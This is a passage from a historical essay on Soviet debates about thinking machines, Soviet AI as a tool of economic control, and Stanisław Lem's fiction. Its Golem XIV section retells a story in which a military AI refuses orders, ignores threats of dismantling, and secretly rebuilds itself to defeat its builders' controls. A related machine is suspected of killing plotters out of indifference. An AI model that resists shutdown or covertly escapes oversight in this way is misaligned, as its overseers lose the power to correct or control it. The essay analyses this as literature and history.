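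Ilyenkov compared this with making idols. The comparison of a person with a machine is true within limits, and it becomes a myth when people forget them. The American Mortimer Taube had attacked the myth of thinking machines from a quite different standpoint in a book that Ilyenkov knew, which came out in Russian in 1964 with a preface by Berg. In a passage that Andy Blunden quoted in a 2019 mailing-list post, Ilyenkov wrote that even Hegel's worship of the logical idea had been more humane than worship of the "cybernetic-mathematical notion".

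Ilyenkov's argument resembles the official answer, that machines are dangerous only under capitalism, but he used the word "machine" for the state bureaucracy as well as the market, and that bureaucracy still existed in the socialist countries. In a 1966 paper on Hegel and alienation, he called the transfer of property to the state only the first step. The next was to give every individual the kind of work and education that a few enjoyed. He feared that cybernetics would give officials an excuse to treat people as components, whereas Hager and his colleagues in East Berlin feared that it would give people a standard for judging the party.

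Ilyenkov's diagnosis is persuasive about the motives of some enthusiasts, but a fear may have a social origin and still be justified. People who live under an economy they cannot control may be quick to imagine machines they cannot control, and engineers may then build such machines. Rezaev and Tregubova add that Ilyenkov did not consider whether intelligent machines might change social relations as well as reflect them. They also doubt that capitalism alone explains the idols, since people have always tended to see a soul, a god or a demon in things.

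Ilyenkov's side was losing ground in his own institute. In 1974 Boris Ukraintsev, a former engineer whose views on programs Gáspár would soon attack, became its director and set up a section on the philosophy of cybernetics. Ilyenkov replied in 1978 with another satire. Its hero, a doctor of "any" sciences, invents a discipline combining dogs and cinema because the Russian words for the study of dogs and for film begin the same way. He plans to work with several academicians, including one whose name is a garbled version of Glushkov's.

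### Dubrovsky and the 1968 exchange

The philosopher David Dubrovsky started his dispute with Ilyenkov in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1968. In *To the 50th Anniversary of Debates with E. V. Ilyenkov*, Dubrovsky (2023) recalls objecting that Ilyenkov and his ally Felix Mikhailov dismissed the question of how mental states relate to brain processes as a pseudo-problem, and that they denied that genes help form a personality, which Ilyenkov attributed "100 per cent" to society. Ilyenkov answered, and Dubrovsky replied in 1969. He recalls that most of the others who wrote for the journal that year took his side.

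In Dubrovsky's theory, a mental state is information carried by a process in the brain. When somebody recognises a friend's face, the image lasts as long as a certain pattern of nerve activity. But the same information can have different carriers, just as a melody can be stored as grooves in a record or as magnetism on a tape. If the mind is information, it could in principle have a carrier other than nerve cells.

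Dubrovsky's position resembles Kolmogorov's, but he asked for more than the right behaviour. He held that a computer has no subjective reality, or inner experience, and that its processing differs in structure and purpose from the processing behind a human self. According to Rezaev and Tregubova, his position allows artificial intelligence in theory, though not necessarily by present methods. In 2023 he and two colleagues argued that a system able to do what people do must be able to act in physical space. Ilyenkov and Dubrovsky never debated thinking machines directly, but they disagreed about machines because they disagreed about people.

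David Bakhurst, a philosopher sympathetic to Ilyenkov, has continued the argument. He holds that thoughts belong to a person and not to a brain, so they are wherever the person is, such as in a library or a pub. Dubrovsky replies that nobody denies that persons think, and that an image which depends on a brain process can equally be attributed to the brain.

Dubrovsky and Ilyenkov each explain something the other neglects. Dubrovsky can explain why a blow on the head interrupts thought and why two children in the same classroom learn differently, while Ilyenkov can explain why a pattern of nerve activity amounts to a thought about roubles. If the same pattern occurred in somebody from a world without money, it would not be a thought about a price. The two explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that a thinking machine would need both the right internal processes and a place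 among people.

Ilyenkov and Dubrovsky also meant different things by "ideal". Dubrovsky used the word for subjective reality, which included a toothache as much as a theorem. Ilyenkov's reply, "The Problem of the Ideal", was published in 1979, after his death. Dubrovsky also saw the difference as political. He argued that a philosophy concerned only with social consciousness offered no defense of the individual mind, which the Soviet state was already trying to keep within the official ideology.

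### The four students from Zagorsk

The boarding school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow, opened in 1963 and used methods that Ivan Sokolyansky and Alexander Meshcheryakov had developed. Teachers began with things the child needed, such as a spoon. The teacher held the child's hand around the spoon, guided it to the mouth, and gradually let go as the child took over the movement. Later, the teacher taught words by finger-spelling them into the child's palm.

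Four of the pupils, Sergei Sirotkin, Natalya Korneeva, Alexander Suvorov and Yuri Lerner, graduated in psychology from Moscow University. In 1977 Ilyenkov presented them in the party journal *Kommunist* as proof of his theory. He wrote that nature gives a deaf-blind child only simple organic needs, and that the child has no psyche and will not develop one unless teachers create it. If so, joint activity with other people can produce a mind from nothing.

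Suvorov expressed the theory in his reply to a student who asked how his mind could have developed when materialists say that everything in the mind comes through the senses. As Chukhrov retells it, he answered that the four did see and hear, with the eyes of their friends and of all humankind.

Dubrovsky at first believed in the experiment. Then one of the students' teachers came to him, and through her he saw the records of the Institute of Defectology, which studied the education of disabled children. None of the four was born deaf-blind. They had lost their sight and hearing fairly late, after they had learned to speak and knew the world. Lerner came to Zagorsk at 17, after finishing three grades at an ordinary school. Two of the four still had some hearing, and the other two had some sight. Suvorov could cross Moscow alone on public transport.

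This is a decisive objection to the claim that the teachers started from nothing. A child who has talked with her family for years has already had the upbringing that, in Ilyenkov's theory, creates a mind. The teaching was still a great achievement, and it shows how far a mind can develop through touch once it has begun to form. But an experiment with only four pupils could not have shown that genes are irrelevant.

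Dubrovsky, a party to the quarrel, calls the whole affair a falsification. The passages he quotes from Ilyenkov's article do not contain the words "from birth". The geneticist Nikolai Dubinin used them in *Kommunist* in 1980, in an article that also accused Dubrovsky of revising Marxism and because of which Dubrovsky nearly lost his post. But Ilyenkov described children without any psyche and then presented these four as proof of what teachers could do for such children, so readers could hardly have understood him otherwise. Dubrovsky is also not the only critic. In the late 1980s Sirotkin, one of the four, and E. K. Shakenova gave the main paper at a conference on the subject and sharply rejected Ilyenkov's denial of heredity. Ilyenkov's followers, among them the philosopher Andrei Maidansky, still defend the experiment.

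Engineers could have learned little about machines even from Ilyenkov's version, because the pupils had human brains, hands, hunger and a sense of touch before any lesson began. Testing his view of thinking machines would require raising a machine as people raise a child.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the question of the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticised artificial intelligence since 1965, and his book *What Computers Can't Do* came out in Russian in 1978. Like Ilyenkov, he objected to the claim that computers would reproduce the human mind, not to computers themselves. He relied on Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Wittgenstein, while Ilyenkov relied on Marx. Dreyfus argued that people understand a situation by being in it, with a body, at a particular time and place, and that no universal set of rules can replace this.

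Rezaev and Tregubova trace the difference between Dreyfus and Ilyenkov to their starting points, the individual for Dreyfus and society for Ilyenkov. They think each misses what the other sees, since Ilyenkov has little to say about what makes one person's life unlike another's and Dreyfus takes no interest in the social relations that machines enter. The two also demand different things of engineers. A robot with an excellent body would fail Ilyenkov's test if it were alone on an island, while a society of machines that only exchanged messages would fail Dreyfus's.

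Computer scientists replied to Dreyfus that machines already did, or soon would do, some of the things he thought impossible. According to Rezaev and Tregubova, this missed his point that machines did not do them the way people do. That makes his position harder to refute, but less relevant to someone who wants to know what machines will be able to do.

The British sociologist Harry Collins was closer to Ilyenkov's view. He argued against Dreyfus that a machine needs to take part in human conversation but does not need a body, because language preserves what people have learned by living. His evidence was Madeleine, a blind woman with cerebral palsy whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. She had never used her hands to explore things, and when she learned to do so late in life, she could work out what an object was from its shape. Collins inferred that she had learned about objects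 from conversation and from books read aloud. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger replied that she still experienced the world through a human body, however limited her experience was.

Language systems are a better test, because they have never had a body. They give sensible advice about moving a sofa round a staircase corner, but occasionally make a mistake that nobody who has carried a sofa would make. This supports Collins's view of how much language alone can teach. It also supports Ilyenkov's account of the ideal, since a system could hardly learn so much from texts unless a large part of human thinking existed outside individual heads. The semiotician Yuri Lotman also looked for intelligence in culture in the 1970s. But if so much thinking is accessible in culture, Ilyenkov needed another reason why a machine could not acquire it. The best candidate in his work is joint labour, which he thought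 more important than language.

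## Soviet artificial intelligence as a tool of control, 1973–1989

While Ilyenkov and Dubrovsky argued about where thoughts are located, engineers and mathematicians at the Soviet Academy of Sciences won recognition for artificial intelligence by describing it as an aid to human thought. Their chief organiser was Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general who had specialised in automatic control and wanted to apply cybernetics to the economy. In 1986, when he asked fellow members of the Academy to set up a council for artificial intelligence, he told them that artificial intelligence in the literal sense did not exist and never would.

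In a 1985 book quoted by Kirtchik, Germogen Pospelov wrote that a computer can produce the same results as human creative work because people have put their knowledge into it, but that it has no intellect of its own. On this view, a chess match against a computer is a match against its programmers. The program does come from its programmers, as Kolman had said of a machine's goals. But a programmer can lose to his own chess program, so playing against the program is not the same as playing against him.

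### The council and the Tbilisi conference

The Academy first used the term "artificial intelligence" officially in 1973, when it set up a Scientific Council on Artificial Intelligence within its Committee on Systems Analysis. A year later the Academy's cybernetics council added a section on the subject. Germogen Pospelov headed both bodies, and Viktor Glushkov and the programmer Andrei Ershov were among the members. Researchers at many institutes now had a regular seminar in Moscow and a label under which to plan projects and attract money.

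In September 1975 the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence met in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. About 220 foreign scientists came, more than a hundred of them from the United States. The international committee included the Americans Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, and Aksel Berg, who had written in 1962 that machines would never think.

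Some of these people already knew one another. Ershov had exchanged letters with Western computer scientists since the late 1950s (Afinogenov 2013, *Andrei Ershov and the Soviet Information Age*). McCarthy wrote to him in 1965 that communism might well be a better system than capitalism, though Afinogenov is not sure McCarthy meant it. Edward Feigenbaum hoped to dial Ershov's computer directly one day, perhaps by satellite.

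A Soviet participant described the American papers as very specific and lacking theoretical justification, "but effective". Soviet specialists thought their theory was about as good as the Americans', and in places better, but saw that the Americans had more money, equipment and trained people. In 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting American universities and companies, including MIT, Stanford, Xerox and IBM. Contacts slowed at the end of the decade, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

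In 1975 the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists capable of leading a project in artificial intelligence. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov estimated that about 250 people worked in the field, while the United States probably had several thousand. The two Soviet figures are not comparable, because the first includes only possible leaders and the second seems to include everyone. Pospelov linked the weakness of the field to the growing Soviet lag in computers and software.

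### Kaissa and Botvinnik's Pioneer

Kaissa, the best-known Soviet program of the 1970s that seemed intelligent, won the first world computer chess championship in 1974. Mikhail Donskoy and colleagues developed it at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Members of the Academy's programme on artificial intelligence often said that programs that played chess or composed music belonged to operations research, the mathematics of finding the best course of action. Kolmogorov had also refused to take the music programs seriously.

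They objected to the method. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Soviet mathematicians Alexander Kronrod, Georgy Adelson-Velsky and Evgeny Landis began in 1958 with a card-game program. It was a fiasco, but they worked out the principle of searching ahead to a limited depth. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves by each side gives about 1.5 million (35⁴) lines of play, and three moves by each side gives about 1.8 billion. A program drops lines that a sensible opponent would never allow and scores the positions at the end of the rest, which is not how human players think.

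Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and former world chess champion, described a master's game in the 1960s as a control system with three levels. The lowest level was the path of a single piece towards a target, the next was the zone of pieces that helped or hindered it, and the top was the whole position, made up of such zones. His program, Pioneer, was meant to consider only moves that served a purpose within a zone. He worked on it with a group of mathematicians and state funding until a few years before his death in 1995, but it never became a competitive player.

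The distinction between search and modelling an expert's thinking mattered because the Academy's specialists wanted to manage systems much less orderly than chess. Search needs exact rules and a reliable score, which chess provides but a factory does not. The specialists hoped that a program modelled on an expert's thinking would carry over to other work. In 1979 Botvinnik proposed using the Pioneer model, which had not yet succeeded at chess, to plan repairs at power stations, and later to plan the national economy for 15 and 25 years ahead.

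In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second. The same narrow definition of artificial intelligence also left out people who studied learning from examples. Mark Aizerman's group, which had built the digit reader, did not belong to the Academy's bodies on artificial intelligence. Neither did Vladimir Vapnik and Alexei Chervonenkis, who worked out how many examples a machine needs before its success on them is a reliable guide to new cases. The language systems of 2026 learn from enormous numbers of examples, so the definition excluded the approach that eventually did best. American researchers made a similar mistake in the 1970s, when most of them turned away from learning machines.

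### How to run a port that nobody can formalise

The computer scientist Dmitry Pospelov became the intellectual leader of Soviet artificial intelligence research. From 1964 to 1970 he ran a seminar with the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin. According to *Rules of creative thinking*, a study of Soviet cybernetic psychology, Pushkin concluded from his experiments that a well-known program by the Americans Herbert Simon and Allen Newell did not capture how people think creatively.

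In their 1972 book *Thinking and Automata*, Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov criticised a later program by the same Americans, the General Problem Solver, for treating a problem as a maze. At each fork, the program chooses the best of the options it is given. They objected that real problems seldom come with a list of options. An old puzzle, for example, asks for four triangles, each side one match long, made from six matches. Nobody can solve it by trying arrangements flat on a table, because the answer is a pyramid.

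They proposed a machine that would store a model of its surroundings and build the maze itself. They called it a giromat, a word from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Magellanic Cloud*. Its stored model resembles the inner model that Georg Klaus admired in East Germany. A defender of the Americans could reply that a giromat would still be searching, but through possible mazes, and that it could never build a maze its model could not describe, so a giromat with a flat model would not find the pyramid either.

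Dmitry Pospelov proposed giving the machine a richer language, and he developed this idea into what he called situational management. He intended it for systems such as a seaport, a city or an ecosystem, which are one of a kind, include people who make their own decisions, and have a purpose that nobody can state as a quantity to maximise.

For example, suppose a port has ten berths, each in one of five conditions, such as free, loading or under repair, and ten ships at anchor, each with one of six kinds of cargo. There are 5¹⁰ × 6¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible situations, but the dispatcher may have only twenty kinds of order to give. The machine therefore has to sort the situations into groups that require the same order, which takes several steps.

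1. The machine describes the situation in statements about things and their relations: a ship carrying fruit is waiting; the berth nearest the cold store is occupied; the ship occupying it carries steel pipes.
2. It checks whether anyone needs to intervene. If the pipes will be ashore within the hour, it does nothing.
3. If not, it drops the details and assigns the case to a class, here "cargo that spoils is waiting for a berth held by cargo that does not".
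4. It looks up what experienced dispatchers do in such cases, which is to move the ship with the pipes.
5. If two orders are possible, such as moving the ship or sending refrigerated lorries to a distant berth, it works out the probable results of each and compares them.
6. Once somebody has carried out the order, it describes the new situation and begins again. If the captain with the pipes refuses to move, his refusal becomes part of the description.

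The descriptions use inexact words, as dispatchers do. Dmitry Pospelov devised what he called pseudo-physical logics for reasoning with terms such as "very close", "quite far" and "neither far nor close". If the crane is very close to the berth and the cold store is very close to the crane, the machine can conclude that the cold store is close to the berth, but not that it is very close. The rules have to weaken the term as the chain of objects grows, because in a row of ten warehouses, each close to the next, the first and last may be quite far apart.

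Kolman held that people cannot transfer to a machine what they cannot describe formally. Situational management answers him well, because people can describe much of what they know in ordinary words, and rules can work with those words. Much of Dmitry Pospelov's material came from Pushkin's studies of railway dispatchers. But the machine copies the dispatchers' habits, including the bad ones, and it has no class for a situation none of them ever met. Kirtchik mentions some applications, or at least experiments, in management, industry and medical diagnosis, but judges that the programme remained far more speculative than its American counterparts.

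### Lotman's argument from culture

Dmitry Pospelov drew on literature as well as the work of dispatchers in his search for a language of situations. He used Vladimir Propp's analysis of Russian fairy tales, which breaks them down into a fixed stock of roles and events, and the work of Yuri Lotman, the leading figure of the Tartu-Moscow school of semiotics, the study of signs. In "Brain – Text – Culture – Artificial Intelligence" (1977), Lotman argued that a theory of artificial intelligence should start from culture, which he regarded as a collective consciousness, rather than from the individual mind.

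Lotman expected an intelligent device to store and transmit texts, transform them correctly by rules, and produce new ones. A computer could do the first two. He considered a text new if nobody could derive it from an old one by fixed rules. A film of *Anna Karenina* is new in this sense, because a novelist who turned it back into a book would not arrive at Tolstoy's, whereas anyone who decodes a message in Morse code gets the original back. Lotman held that such novelty requires at least two languages that do not fully translate into each other, such as words and pictures. He found this arrangement in the two halves of the brain and, on a larger scale, in culture.

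Lotman's criterion, that a text is new if the original cannot be recovered from it, is more precise than the usual Soviet claim that machines cannot create, and it can be tested. If a language system of 2026 turns a poem into a description of a painting, then turns the description back into a poem, the result will not be the original poem. By Lotman's criterion, the system has produced a new text. But a careless typist also meets the criterion, since the original cannot be recovered once information is lost. The criterion therefore needs a way to distinguish invention from damage. Lotman could answer that a culture does this by keeping some new texts and forgetting others. In that case, the novelty of a machine's text depends on who reads it, as it does for a human writer's.

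### From Glushkov's network to Granit

The economy was the largest system that Soviet specialists hoped to control by computer. Glushkov, who believed that computers could in principle model any thought process, had proposed a national network in the early 1960s, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. A main centre in Moscow would connect to computing centres in a hundred or more large cities and, through them, to some 20,000 local points at factories and offices. Managers would report electronically, and authorised planners anywhere in the country could consult the data.

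The plan circulated among the ministries for years. In October 1970 it reached the Politburo, which approved only a reduced version. By Glushkov's account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, had praised a poultry farm in Minsk where a computer turned the lights and music on and off for the hens. During the 1970s, ministries and factories installed many separate management systems.

Slava Gerovitch thinks the trouble went deeper than rivalry between ministries. According to summaries of his work on the page *History of cybernetics*, he argues that lower officials distorted their reports to look successful. The centre therefore received a flood of inaccurate information, while people exchanged accurate information only locally, like black-market goods. A national network would have carried the false figures to Moscow faster. In Baltic Worlds' *The cybernetics scare and the origins of the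 internet*, Gerovitch writes that the language of cybernetics made biological, technical and social problems all seem to have similar solutions. Klaus had made this mistake in East Germany when he treated factory reports like an engineer's signals.

In the 1980s Germogen Pospelov tried again with a project called Granit (Granite). It was meant to connect the existing management systems into what he called distributed artificial intelligence and, at a higher level, to coordinate the planning bodies. Earlier planning models had worked only with numbers, but Granit would also accept descriptions in words. A ministry might then learn that a supplier was "unreliable" before this appeared in the figures, although officials could distort descriptions as easily as figures.

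Some of Dmitry Pospelov's colleagues had doubted since the 1960s that a centre could control such a system at all. The mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin had studied games played by very simple automata. In one game, each of a hundred automata answers yes or no, and a referee then rewards or fines each one with a probability that depends only on how many answered yes. Suppose rewards are most likely when thirty answer yes. The automata cannot see one another or the total. Each keeps its answer while it is rewarded and changes it after enough fines. If their memories are long enough, about thirty end up answering yes.

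In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky, a former collaborator of Tsetlin's, published a popular book on such systems called *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*. Kirtchik sees it as a potentially subversive picture of society, because the Soviet state ran its economy from the top. Tsetlin's game is less subversive than the book's title, however, because a referee still decides how many yeses to reward, and whoever writes the reward rule steers the group without giving orders.

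The Academy turned its section on artificial intelligence into a council in 1987, and a Soviet Association for Artificial Intelligence followed in 1989 with Dmitry Pospelov as its president. By then many reformers wanted the market to coordinate the economy. Ershov had put his hopes in personal computers. In 1988 he argued in *Kommunist* that they would make access to information more democratic and strengthen private initiative at the expense of the bureaucracy. He led a campaign, begun in 1985, to teach every schoolchild to use a computer, but it had collapsed by 1991.

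### Kirtchik and Gerovitch on why Soviet AI was about control

Kirtchik thinks that the refusal to credit machines with thought helped shape this programme. American researchers, in her account, treated mind and computer as alike and tried to reproduce the reasoning of an individual. Soviet researchers believed that human thinking comes from society, and concentrated on helping people coordinate large systems. Her 2023 article also gives weight to the influence of control theory, while *Les vues soviétiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts more emphasis on an intellectual and ideological foundation that Soviet researchers shared.

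This explains the field's vocabulary very well, including Germogen Pospelov's strange speech of 1986, but it explains the interest in control less well. Glushkov, who designed the most ambitious control scheme, did not reject the idea that machines could think. His network was already under discussion in 1964, when the CIA judged that Kolmogorov's functional view of thinking was starting to prevail. A simpler explanation for the interest in control is that the programme's leaders came from control engineering. Germogen Pospelov had spent his career in it, and Dmitry Pospelov's Laboratory of Problems of Artificial Intelligence had once been the Laboratory of Large Systems.

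Gerovitch's 2011 chapter "Artificial Intelligence With a National Face" offers a different explanation. As Kirtchik summarises it, Americans think of freedom as choice and so modelled thinking as choosing, whereas Russian culture has contempt for freedom of choice and values creativity highly. Kirtchik objects that Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanical activity, not with choice. She is right about most of the texts, from the 1955 defence of cybernetics onwards. But Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov attacked the maze model because it reduced thinking to choosing among given options, which fits Gerovitch's account better than hers.

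The nationality of the Soviet critics need not explain their attacks on artificial intelligence. The psychologist Pushkin had experiments to support him, and the American Hubert Dreyfus also denied that fixed rules capture how people understand a situation. In *Learning With Machines*, the historian Ekaterina Babintseva finds that psychologists in both countries borrowed from information theory and computer science to measure thinking, and that people in both regarded the mind as an economic resource that computers could develop. *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible* (Tatarchenko, Yermakova and de Mol, 2022) traces the human-centred outlook of Soviet logicians to Russian science around 1900. If this is right, Marxism was not the only source of that outlook.

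Gerovitch also makes a milder claim, that researchers in both countries were looking for universal laws of thought but took their examples from how their own societies organised work and made decisions. This is easier to believe because it doesn't assume a national attitude to freedom. A Soviet researcher looking for an example of a hard decision would naturally think of a railway dispatcher or a planning ministry, whether or not he believed that a machine could think.

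## Golem XIV, Lem's later judgement of AI and his readers today, 1973–2026

Veniamin Pushkin and Dmitry Pospelov proposed a machine to help people with hard decisions and took its name, the giromat, from an early novel by Stanisław Lem. In 1973, a year after their book came out, Lem published "Golem XIV", a story about a machine that refuses to help. It is his fullest portrait of an intelligence above the human level. His first fictional machines had much more ordinary wishes.

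The machine in "The Friend", from Lem's 1959 collection *Invasion from Aldebaran*, wants power over humanity. It cannot move, so it works through Harden, a lonely man who runs its errands and thinks it is his friend. The method is still worth considering, because a machine that can only talk could do a great deal through people who trust it. But the machine's motive is that of a human tyrant, and there is no obvious reason why a machine would have it. In "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), the inventor of a thinking machine realizes that it makes humans superfluous. He destroys it, knowing that someone else will find the formula.

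By 1964 Lem had stopped believing in the tyrant. In *Summa Technologiae*, his long book of speculation about technology, he expected engineers to build intelligence amplifiers, machines that solve problems their makers cannot, and to use them as black boxes whose workings nobody knows. He also dismissed the revolt of the robots. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes the passage, in which Lem traces all such myths to a habit of picturing machines as people. Lem added that there would be "dangers that we cannot even imagine today", and he tried to imagine some of them in "Golem XIV".

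### The strategist that lost interest in war

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to books that do not exist, Lem presents *Golem XIV* as the front matter of a volume of lectures by a computer. A scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) writes the foreword, and a retired general answers him. The 1981 edition added an afterword by another scientist and a second long lecture, which Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII* dates to August of that year.

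In the story, the United States sets out in the 1980s to automate its supreme command. Progress is slow until the engineers start breeding machines instead of designing them. Programs evolve at night, when the federal computer network is idle, and pass through sixty-five generations in barely a decade, about one every eight weeks.

The builders give these machines values, including the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President. They build the values into the machine's structure, as evolution built the sexual urge into people, because a mind can revise a moral code it was taught but cannot get rid of such an urge by deciding to. A professor named Patch warns that a machine may still come to question every principle its makers instilled, and that it may find indirect ways to resist an order it cannot oppose openly. The White House ridicules him. A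 machine of "unimpeachable morals" then withstands every attempt to subvert it, and public opposition fades.

In Lem's *Golem XIV*, an American military programme spends 276 billion dollars on computers that turn out to be philosophers. In 2023 Golem XII refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence, and the authorities dismantle it. Its successor, Golem XIV, tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and does not change its mind when threatened with dismantling. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie, is educated for nine months and then stops answering anyone.

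The most worrying detail, which comes from the general, is that Golem had been secretly rebuilding itself until it could defeat every means of control its builders had. When a congressional committee raises this, Golem compares itself to Daedalus, who did not tell King Minos what one can do with feathers and wax. Lem does not choose between the general, who thinks the builders would have been mad not to want control, and the scientist, who thinks it is worse to want a slave than to deceive a slave-owner.

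The hidden rebuilding also explains why the earlier tests gave so little protection. They showed how one machine behaved at one time, and even a perfect test reveals little about what the machine has turned itself into a few days later.

### Why would it disobey?

A witness at the official inquiry says that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave. He may mean that a sufficiently intelligent machine comes to reject the goals its builders gave it, as some adults give up the religion of their childhood. But the builders may have failed to give Golem those goals at all, and it may only have acted as if it had them while it was weak.

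If greater intelligence leads a machine to reject bad orders, people have more to fear from a stupid weapon than from a clever one. Otherwise, a machine with a cruel purpose will become better at being cruel as it grows more intelligent.

The story seems to me to have more room for the failed builders than its characters notice.

People usually abandon a belief because of something else they care about, such as truth or fairness. Golem also has a motive, a "purely intellectual curiosity" that nothing can restrain. Nobody in the Pentagon ordered it, so it presumably came from the breeding. In that case Golem never rose above all goals, because it kept the one its evolution had given it and dropped only those the engineers had added.

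### Indifference and the flies

The foreword describes Golem's motives as alien and treats this as reassuring, since Golem has no interest in power and humanity is therefore in no danger of a takeover. The afterword, written twenty years later by a colleague of the foreword's writer, undermines this reassurance.

It describes a secret group, the Hussites, who plan to drive a truck of dynamite under the building that houses Golem. The truck's brakes jam, and on the next attempt the radio that steers it fails. Then the two people in charge fall ill with meningitis, and a gas tank explodes and burns their replacements. The dynamite then goes off during loading and kills four people. One of the plotters marks the accidents on a map and finds that each happened farther from the building than the last.

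In the afterword, Popp says he thinks Honest Annie was responsible for the Hussites' deaths, though he admits that his evidence is circumstantial. He compares her to a man at his desk who chases away a fly and swats it if it keeps coming back, without wondering about its motives. In his view, Annie wanted nothing from the Hussites, had no quarrel with humanity, and killed them out of indifference.

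Golem itself is gentler, and thinks that forcing humanity into some ideal order would be as senseless as using force on a geometrical problem. This is a good reason not to rule people, but it doesn't give Golem a reason not to move them out of the way. Golem's curiosity also requires physical resources. It obtains a thick new dome for its building, apparently to leave itself room to grow, and its last lecture describes higher minds that turn themselves into stars. Popp explains that Golem and Annie left because further growth on this planet was physically impossible. Humanity was therefore lucky that they looked elsewhere for what they needed.

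On the night after that lecture, the power consumption of both buildings rises at ten past two and stops nine minutes later. Specialists find damage that seems deliberate and cannot be repaired. Nobody learns whether the machines travelled somewhere or destroyed themselves trying, and the public, rather relieved, forgets them.

In the last lecture, Golem also warns of a danger that does not depend on machines rebelling. It tells its audience that they are filling their surroundings with artificial intelligence without ever having decided to. Within a century or so, it says, they will be the "stupidest part" of what they have built, enjoying the benefits of intelligence but no longer using their own. Glushkov had counted on people to keep choosing the most general tasks. In Golem's forecast, people may well go on choosing, but they choose comfort, and their programmed surroundings eventually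 fight wars over it. Some writers on AI risk now call a similar process gradual disempowerment.

### Could anyone check what it said?

According to the foreword, Golem thinks up to 400,000 times as fast as a human, so an hour of its thought corresponds to about 46 years of ours. Visitors at MIT can see three indicators that show how much power it is using, what share of it is attending to the session and how many other connections it has open. The instructions warn them that these measure physical processes, not the quality of the thought. Golem, meanwhile, can build a model of a visitor and predict what they will say.

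According to a spoof encyclopaedia in the same collection, translation would not help, because Golem mostly uses a language so compressed that one of its sentences would take some 135 years to say in ordinary words. People could follow the translation only if someone shortened it, and no one could do that without first understanding it.

The barrier need not be as complete as Lem makes it look. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof, and people could see that Golem's predictions about young scientists came true. The difficulty remains for advice that offers neither a proof nor an early test, such as a strategy for the next fifty years, which is the kind of advice the Pentagon had wanted.

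### "Non Serviam" and the makers' duties

Two years before "Golem XIV", Lem asked what makers owe to the minds they make. His "Non Serviam", from *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), reviews an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who raises communities of artificial persons inside a computer. They live in a mathematical world, know nothing of the laboratory and need company to develop speech. Ilyenkov had insisted that anyone who wanted to model human thought would have to build a whole society of machines, as Dobb does.

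His creatures argue about whether somebody made them and what they would owe him. One, Adan, reasons that a maker who left his own existence in doubt could not justly punish those who doubt it, and that making someone does not give the maker a right to love or service. The title, "I will not serve", is traditionally attributed to Satan, but here it follows from a patient argument.

Dobb listens and agrees. He could reveal himself or add an afterlife with rewards, but he thinks doing either would be shameful. The university has to pay for the electricity, and one day his superiors will tell him to switch off the computer, which will end its inhabitants' world. He can promise only to put that day off as long as possible.

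The story takes for granted that the creatures have experiences, which many Soviet critics of thinking machines would have denied. If those critics are right, Dobb has no more duties to the creatures than to characters in a novel. Otherwise, he can't justify switching them off by saying they would never know, since a person who dies asleep also loses something. Lem had made the point more bluntly in a comic tale of 1965, in which the inventor Trurl builds a miniature kingdom for a deposed tyrant to torment. His friend Klapaucius is horrified and tells him that if the subjects behave in every way as if they suffer, Trurl has created real suffering.

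### Lem on his own forecasts

Lem wrote no more fiction after the 1980s. Brázda (2021), in *Kybernétův skeptický stín*, examines why he stopped and notes that Lem kept writing about the same themes in theoretical and philosophical essays.

In "Thirty Years Later" (1991), Lem looked back at *Summa Technologiae* and answered the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who had reviewed the book harshly when it appeared. His best evidence was virtual reality, which he had described under the name "phantomatics" and which engineers were by then building. He was less proud of the book as a piece of writing, and admitted in a sentence that Brown quotes, "Even the overall structure eluded me at the time".

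He could not claim such success for machine intelligence. His essays and magazine columns of the 1990s, collected in *The Secret of the Chinese Room* (1996) and *The Megabit Bomb* (1999), are mostly sceptical about the programs of the day, which he thought understood nothing. He worried more about the internet, which carries nonsense and fraud as readily as knowledge. Lem died in 2006, before anyone had shown what programs could do by learning from huge collections of text, so his scepticism was a fair judgement of the machines he knew.

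In a note on Lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Lem says that while writing Golem's lectures he concluded that a brain can exist without a personality, which is why Golem regards playing a character as a constraint on its mind. He adds that many of Golem's opinions on the accidental origin of man were his own, stated with more pathos, but that he did not share its view that human emotions are redundant.

### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

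Lem drew on other thinkers for these ideas. In the late 1940s he belonged to a circle in Kraków, run by the psychologist Mieczysław Choynowski, that received scientific books from the West, and he read Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary beside him. Soviet libraries soon withdrew the book. The foreword to "Golem XIV" names Wiener, Turing and John von Neumann among the machine's intellectual ancestors.

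Wiener had written about obedience thirteen years earlier, in a 1960 article in *Science*. He compared the clever machine to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Lem's witness says almost the same thing. It is unclear whether Lem had read that article, but he had read enough Wiener to arrive at the idea. Lem describes a different kind of failure, however. The clay golem in Wiener's lecture floods the house because it will not stop doing its job, while Lem's Golem never starts its job.

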